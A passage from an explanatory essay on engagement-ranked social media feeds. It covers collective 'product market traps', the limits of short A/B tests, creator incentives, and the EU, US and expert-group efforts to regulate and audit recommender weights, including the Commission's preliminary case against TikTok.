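People may also stay on a platform because leaving by themselves is worse than leaving along with other users. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this with more than 1,000 American college students in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They asked how much money students would need, or would pay, to have their accounts switched off for four weeks in different circumstances. Some offers were real, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

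| Average value that users placed on four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else keeps their account | $55 | $47 |
| The researchers also ask other students to leave | $39 | $37 |
| All participating students at the university leave or stay together | −$24 | −$6 |

A platform that measures retention sees the first row. Users valued TikTok at $55, so they had good reason to keep using it. But on average the same users would have paid $24 to switch it off for all the participants on their campus, including themselves. Students who didn't use TikTok were even keener to get rid of it, which suggests that other people's use made their lives worse.

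Participants who kept using a platform they wished did not exist most often cited a fear of missing out. It was the main reason for 76% of them on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. Only 5% of participants wanted a world without Maps, an app included for comparison because it has no social side.

The share of users who appear trapped depends on how the question is asked. For TikTok, 60% of users put a negative value on having it on campus for the next four weeks, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it. A shared month off may appeal to people who wouldn't want to lose the app for good. For Instagram the figures were 46% and 57%, so the direct question gave the higher estimate. The sample covers only college students, who may feel more pressure to stay on the apps than older adults with scattered friends.

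Waiting longer wouldn't help the platform detect such a trap. Suppose it alerted users whenever several of their friends were chatting without them. Users would open the app more often and be less likely to quit, because staying away would feel worse. Retention would rise in the first week and stay up, even if everyone wished the alert did not exist.

### Users who are not worth keeping happy

The second premise fails when a company earns more by driving some users away. Suppose 100 users bring in $5 a month each, and a change to the feed raises that to $6 but makes ten of them leave. Revenue rises from $500 to $540, so a company with perfect foresight would make the change. Pandora's long experiment suggests that such trade-offs occur in practice, since the extra ads may well have earned more than the company lost from reduced listening.

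The users who remain may be worse off too. Someone stays as long as the service is better than their next best option, so the threat of leaving protects them only down to that level. If an app is worth $10 a month more to someone than the alternative, the company can take away $9 of that value without losing them.

Competition raises this level by giving users better alternatives. It works less well when a user's friends are all on the same app, because a rival with a better feed is of little use without them.

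### Why a two-week test misses slow effects

Companies can't respond to losses they don't measure. At the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, people from social media companies estimated that a ranking change's effect on daily users has a half-life of around a month, meaning half of the final effect appears by then. If the effect approaches its final size smoothly, a one-week test shows about 15% of it, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%.

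That is only a matter of scale, and a company could correct for it by multiplying. The sign can change when a fast effect and a slow one pull in opposite directions. Suppose that demoting clickbait immediately costs a platform 0.5% of its daily users, and that growing trust in the feed eventually brings in 1%, with a half-life of a month:

| Length of test | Measured effect on daily users |
|---|---|
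| 1 week | −0.35% |
| 2 weeks | −0.22% |
| 1 month | 0 |
| 3 months | +0.38% |
| 1 year | +0.50% |

A company that decided after two weeks would reject a change that would have gained it users.

The usual remedy is to predict the long-run effect from early signs. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that the short-run effect on the same metric is often hard to beat as a predictor. This works for most changes, but in the clickbait example it predicts the wrong direction. Another approach is to find which early behaviour correlates with later retention among ordinary users. The correlation can be misleading because people with more free time tend to do more of everything, both now and later. Researchers who tried such methods on Pandora's data often got biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign.

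Goodhart's law applies here too. One participant gave the example of a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending notifications every seven days, without making anyone more likely to be active on day 60.

Tests can miss the most dissatisfied people. A test includes only people who open the app during the test, and frequent users are the most likely to do so. It therefore can't show whether a better feed would have kept a former user who gave up on it last year.

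### Creators respond to the whole system

Running a test for years doesn't solve the problem that both groups of viewers see posts from the same creators. In a commentary, Clementson treats engagement ranking as a selection environment for posts, and uses this to explain how experiments can find mixed effects on individual opinions while the supply of information gets worse.

A hypothetical example shows how much a test could miss. Suppose 10% of posts are outraged, and the ranking gives each of them 1.5 times the audience of a calm post. Each month, creators make each kind of post in proportion to the total audience that kind received the month before. The ratio of outraged to calm posts then grows by half every month, so outraged posts make up 56% of the supply after six months and 94% after a year.

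Now suppose the platform tests a ranking that removes the advantage for 1% of viewers. Across all viewers, an outraged post still gets 1.495 times the audience of a calm one, so creators have almost no reason to change. After a year, 93% of posts are outraged, for both the test group and everyone else. If the platform had changed the ranking for all viewers at the start, the share would have stayed at 10%. Real creators have other motives and don't copy success so mechanically, but the test would understate the benefit even if they responded much less.

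The publishers and parties that moved towards outrage after Facebook's 2018 change are an example of creators responding to ranking, although the evidence comes from their own accounts rather than an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues also report that many publishers say ranking affects them in ways that tests on individual users don't capture. The long tests of chronological feeds measured only the effects on viewers. The Bluesky experiment found no significant change in what participants posted, but it could not test this mechanism because it changed what participants saw, not who saw their posts.

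*PinEqualizer* explains why Pinterest doesn't rely on experiments that split the posts as well as the users. In a test on 5% of the platform, those users would see only 5% of the content, so their behaviour would not show how people respond to the full selection. A platform could instead change the ranking for a whole country, but it would have few countries to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

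Pinterest combines its long-term holdout with two faster measures. One counts how many new items "graduate", meaning they collect enough reactions for the system to predict their appeal. The other is a metric from ordinary user tests that is sensitive enough to guide launch decisions. Pinterest then uses the holdout to check whether optimizing for the faster measures leads to long-term gains.

### Which conflicts a longer horizon eases

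Longer measurement helps most when the people harmed notice the harm and can easily go elsewhere. Clickbait, irrelevant notifications and poor search results all fit that description. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people at first had to refine their searches more, which can look like engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. For problems like these, a company that looks a year ahead has a selfish reason to do what users want, and the main obstacle is the cost of a long test.

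Overuse is harder to detect, because people may notice it and still return every day. Measuring over a longer horizon would identify only those it eventually drove away. To find the rest, the platform would have to ask users whether they had spent more time than they wanted, or offer time limits and see who used them. Even that might not reveal the collective trap, since each student who stayed on Instagram was making a sensible choice given what the others did.

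The woman in the earlier example who returns every evening to weight-loss videos counts as excellent retention, even though the videos make her ill. The teacher whom a post falsely accused has no account, so he can't leave. If the accusation brings readers back for updates, it will improve the long-run metrics. Harm to people like him reduces a company's profit only if someone else makes it costly. Advertisers may withdraw, or a court may hold the company liable, as one did in March 2026 when it found against Meta and Google for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Even a company that measured retention perfectly for ten years would need a separate limit on harm to people who don't use its platform.

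## Who sets the weights and constraints

Optimisation can keep satisfaction above a floor, but it can't determine where the floor should be. In the three-video example, a floor of 0.45 gives 8.5 minutes of watching per showing and a floor of 0.6 gives 7. Both results lie on the Pareto frontier, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. Somebody has to decide whether 15 more satisfied viewers per 100 showings are worth losing 150 minutes of watching.

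The company that runs the recommender nearly always sets the weights and constraints. Users can adjust some of its choices, and in the past few years governments have begun to overrule others.

### The company

A company knows more about its ranking system than anyone else and can change it faster. It can try a new weight on a million people and withdraw it the same week. Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero without any law requiring it, and YouTube can refit its weights every day. European officials, by contrast, spent two and a half years developing the tools for their investigation of TikTok (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The effect of a weight fixed by law would also start to drift as soon as the company updated its model.

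But a company that fully understands a harm may still have little reason to prevent it. Suppose that lowering the limit on distressing videos from 2% of views to 1% would cost a platform $1 million a month in advertising and spare its users harm that they would pay $4 million to avoid. If the platform recovers only $500,000 of that benefit because users stay longer, it will leave the limit at 2%. TikTok's reviewers described a similar trade-off between safety and business metrics when explaining why the company had withheld a safeguard from its holdout group.

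Competition makes this worse, because a platform that tightens its limits alone may lose users to one that doesn't.

### The user

Only the viewer knows some of the relevant facts, such as whether weight-loss videos are helping or doing harm. If viewers set their own limits, nobody has to impose the same trade-off between objectives on everyone. Viewers could also choose a different ranking, as Bluesky's users can. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling.

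Few people use such controls. Suppose a setting removes 80% of distressing videos for anyone who turns it on, and 3% of users do. If those users saw as many distressing videos as everyone else, total views of distressing videos on the platform fall by only 2.4%. If they accounted for 30% of those views, the total falls by 24%. A control with few users can therefore still do a lot of good if they are the people who see distressing videos most often, but those people may not look for a settings menu.

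For everybody else, the default decides, and the company sets the default.

User controls also can't address harm to other people. Readers who enjoy the false accusation against the teacher have no reason to filter it out, and a student who switches to a calmer feed is still on a campus where everyone else is on TikTok. Stated preferences have weaknesses even for the user's own feed. For example, people tend to remove political opponents.

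### The state, and the European case against TikTok

A government can take into account people who don't use the platform, and it can bind all the competitors at once. That would help with the collective trap, since many students would give up TikTok if everyone else did. A government's main weakness is that it knows less than the company and acts slowly. Letting officials decide what people see is also dangerous, because a ministry that could set the weight on "divisive" posts could use it to demote its critics' posts.

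The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, announced preliminary findings against TikTok on 6 November 2026. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a feedback loop in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

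Officials told journalists that they had studied about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. Martin said they deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". The case therefore concerns repetition, and TikTok couldn't answer it by removing more videos.

The officials also said that TikTok's own remedies don't work, because its "dispersion" techniques don't vary the feed enough, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to prioritize users' explicit wishes over implicit signals such as viewing time. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) lists the press release's examples of what TikTok should do, including disabling viewing time as an indicator, making controls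 easier to find and testing the algorithm regularly.

These findings are not final. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover only if it confirms the findings. According to Bot Mutiny, a TikTok spokesperson told The Record that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that the company gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience". The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which makes the dispute hard for outsiders to judge.

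TikTok's formula isn't public, but a made-up one shows how the effect of tapping "not interested" could wear off. Suppose each second of predicted viewing adds 0.1 to a video's score, and a viewer would watch a weight-loss video for 40 seconds and a cooking video for 20. The scores are 4 and 2. The viewer taps "not interested" on the weight-loss video, which lowers its score by 3, to 1, and puts the cooking video first. If that penalty halves every two days, the scores two days later are 2.5 and 2, and the weight-loss video ranks first again.

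Reducing the weight on viewing time to 0.04 a second would delay the weight-loss video's return to nearly four days. A penalty that never faded would keep the video down at the original weight or the reduced one. If viewing time had no weight, even a faded penalty would keep it down, as long as nothing else in the score favoured it.

Removing viewing time would discard useful information, though. On a feed that plays automatically, most people rarely press anything, so a quick swipe is often the only sign that a video bored someone. A platform could still use viewing time to predict survey answers, as the YouTube Shorts model does, while giving it no weight of its own. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept that.

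Giving more weight to what users say they want would help people who have asked for fewer weight-loss videos and still get them, but it would not help a woman who gives those videos five stars even though they make her ill. To protect her, the system would have to limit how often it shows them, whatever she says she wants.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 34 of the act requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including how the design of their recommenders contributes to those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that Article 28 requires all but the smallest platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for those users.

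In mathematical terms, Article 34 requires a measurement, and Article 35 adds a constraint of the form

harm ≤ *b*

without giving a value for *b*. The company proposes how to measure harm and how much of it is acceptable, and the Commission can then object.

Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's 2025 risk report describes models for avoiding series of similar videos but not how much repetition they allow. TikTok wrote only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". It gave one set of ratings to a category that includes repeated content, extended use and social comparison, so readers can't tell how serious it thought the repetition was.

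TikTok rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium", citing removal figures for videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion, which spaces out videos on the same theme, works on videos that TikTok doesn't remove, so those figures can't show whether someone still gets five in a row. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, which is weak evidence that their feeds changed.

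A more precise rule might allow no more than 1% of users to receive over 20 videos a day on any listed theme. The Commission, TikTok and anyone else could then debate whether 20 is the right limit. The case for vaguer wording is that a platform could treat 20 as a quota, and that an official list of themes would soon be out of date.

### The KIDS Act

The Commission proposed a separate law for minors, the EU KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. The draft has more than 40 articles, according to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. The act would turn some of the Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on protecting minors into rules that apply directly in every member state.

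Children under 13 generally couldn't have their own accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could use a "mini account" set up by a parent and limited to an hour a day, and from 15 they could open an account themselves. Article 9 would prohibit designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, including autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks. The design rules would protect all users except those the platform has established are over 18.

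According to Martin, the act would also ban platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule.

A great deal depends on "solely". Suppose a platform scores the three videos by

minutes + 1 × satisfaction

The recommender no longer relies solely on engagement, but it will still show video A every time because satisfaction affects the choice only when its weight reaches 10. A legal minimum weight wouldn't help much, since a company can offset it by changing the scale of its predictions. A minimum result, such as a required score in surveys of children about their feeds, would be harder to meet without changing what the recommender shows.

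The act would also need to define "engagement signal". Most platforms at the workshop on non-engagement signals predicted survey answers partly from behaviour. A score based on those predictions uses engagement to estimate users' stated preferences, so a lawyer could argue either that it is an engagement signal or that it isn't.

The 2025 guidelines already distinguish implicit signals, such as scrolling, from explicit ones, such as choosing topics or answering surveys. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, says they are the first regulatory framework to do so. The guidelines also recommend that users' feedback have a "lasting impact" on their feed. In the weight-loss example, this would mean a penalty that fades slowly or not at all.

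Some politicians want to go further by banning engagement-based recommenders for minors and stopping platforms from profiling them to choose their content, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. The ban would set the weight on every engagement signal to zero for these users. Parliament adopted a resolution on protecting minors online in November 2025 by 483 votes to 82, but it can't pass a law by resolution. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, notes that the KIDS Act also needs the support of the member states as well as Parliament, and the Commission is still gathering feedback on it.

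### Time limits and feed laws in the United States

American states have mostly acted on how long teenagers use an app and whether their feeds are personalised. In 2025, Alabama sued TikTok over harm to young people, and the company settled in September 2026, three days before the trial was due to start. According to *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026), teenagers in the state will have a two-hour daily limit and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. The app will also prompt them to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use.

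The time limit applies to each person, so a low average can't mask heavy use. But it doesn't change the ranking, so someone could still watch 480 fifteen-second videos about the same thing in two hours. The pauses are closer to a remedy for the problem in the two-selves model, because they interrupt automatic watching and give the thoughtful self a chance to stop.

Accounts of the settlement differ on how it changes teenagers' feeds. Huamani reports that teenagers will have the option of a non-personalised feed. Everett (2026), in *AG Steve Marshall claims third Big Tech scalp of 2026*, writes that TikTok must make it the default, and Mallon (2026), in *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal*, describes an end to the customised For You page. The difference matters a lot because few people change a default, as Meta found with hidden like counts.

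Meta had accepted similar terms in August in a settlement with nearly every state, while denying liability. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* reports that Meta is withholding about $5.3 billion until Google and TikTok adopt comparable measures. Meta therefore pays less if its rivals keep looser rules, which partly offsets the competitive disadvantage of acting first. The arrangement also gives the states a large financial reason to pursue Google and TikTok.

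In 2024, New York and California passed laws against what they call addictive feeds. Both bar platforms from using information about a minor or the minor's device to choose and order posts, unless a parent consents. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow, for instance in chronological order. New York's law won't take effect until 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025. That same month, a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law, but individual companies can still challenge the feed rule as it applies to them. From January 2027, California's law will also require platforms to establish that a user isn't a minor before showing a personalised feed.

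These laws remove almost every personal signal from the score. Without a record of what someone has watched, a feed can't use their history to draw them into a rabbit hole, or detect that they have seen 20 sad videos today and show something else. A strict ban on personal signals would therefore rule out the per-person limits on repetition that the TikTok case seems to call for. Losing those limits matters less if the feed contains only accounts that the teenager chose to follow, though some teenagers will follow accounts that are bad for them.

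### "Better Feeds"

*Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes a middle course between engagement ranking and a ban on personalisation. It argues that platforms should design their feeds for long-term user value, meaning what people would endorse on reflection. This would change the ranking objective but still let platforms use personal data to pursue it.

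The group's proposals cover three things:

- **Disclosure.** Platforms would publish the signals and weights in their ranking, how they measure long-term value, and which metrics they use to judge their product teams.
- **Choice and defaults.** Every user could choose a feed built for long-term value, and minors would get one by default.
- **Measurement.** Platforms would run long-term holdout experiments and publish the results, with independent auditors to check them.

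Including the metrics for product teams is unusual and sensible. A company can publish a formula that gives satisfaction a large weight, but if it promotes engineers for raising watch time, they will find other ways to raise it.

Long holdouts could leave people without a safeguard for months, so the rules would have to limit the holdouts' size and require the company to measure harm. The hardest choice is how to measure "long-term value", and if the company makes that choice, it still sets the weights.

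### Can outsiders check?

A rule is much weaker if only the company can tell whether it is complying. For each of these rules, the table gives a test that needs no access to the company's servers, if there is one.

| Rule | Effect on the ranking | Test from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Disable viewing time | Removes a signal | Linger on a theme with one account, swipe past it with another, and compare their feeds |
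| Favour explicit wishes | Changes weights | Tap "not interested" and count similar videos for a month |
| Assess and reduce risks | Requires measurement, plus a limit of unstated size | Read the risk report, but the data behind it are internal |
| Don't rely solely on engagement | Requires some other weight above zero | None that would detect a tiny weight |
| Two hours a day | Caps each person's time, not the ranking | Use a teenager's account for two hours |
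| Non-personalised feed | Removes all personal signals | Give two accounts different histories and compare their feeds |
| Publish weights and holdout results | Requires disclosure and measurement | Read them, but confirming them takes an auditor inside |

The paired tests compare what goes into the system with what comes out, so testers don't need to know the formula. If two new accounts differ only in how long they linger on sad videos, and one soon gets far more of them, then viewing time or something closely tied to it is still affecting the feed. One Commission official told journalists that the TikTok investigation "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", although investigators did obtain internal documents and data.

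However, a platform that recognised test accounts could give them a better feed than real teenagers get. Test accounts also provide less information than they seem to. Suppose a rule allows at most 10% of a teenager's videos to share one theme, and an auditor collects 20,000 videos from test accounts. If every video were an independent draw, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points. But a rabbit hole affects a whole account. If the 20,000 videos came from 100 accounts, they might provide little more information than 100 independent draws, and the margin could be as wide as 6 points. Running the same accounts for longer would barely narrow it, so the auditor would need more accounts.
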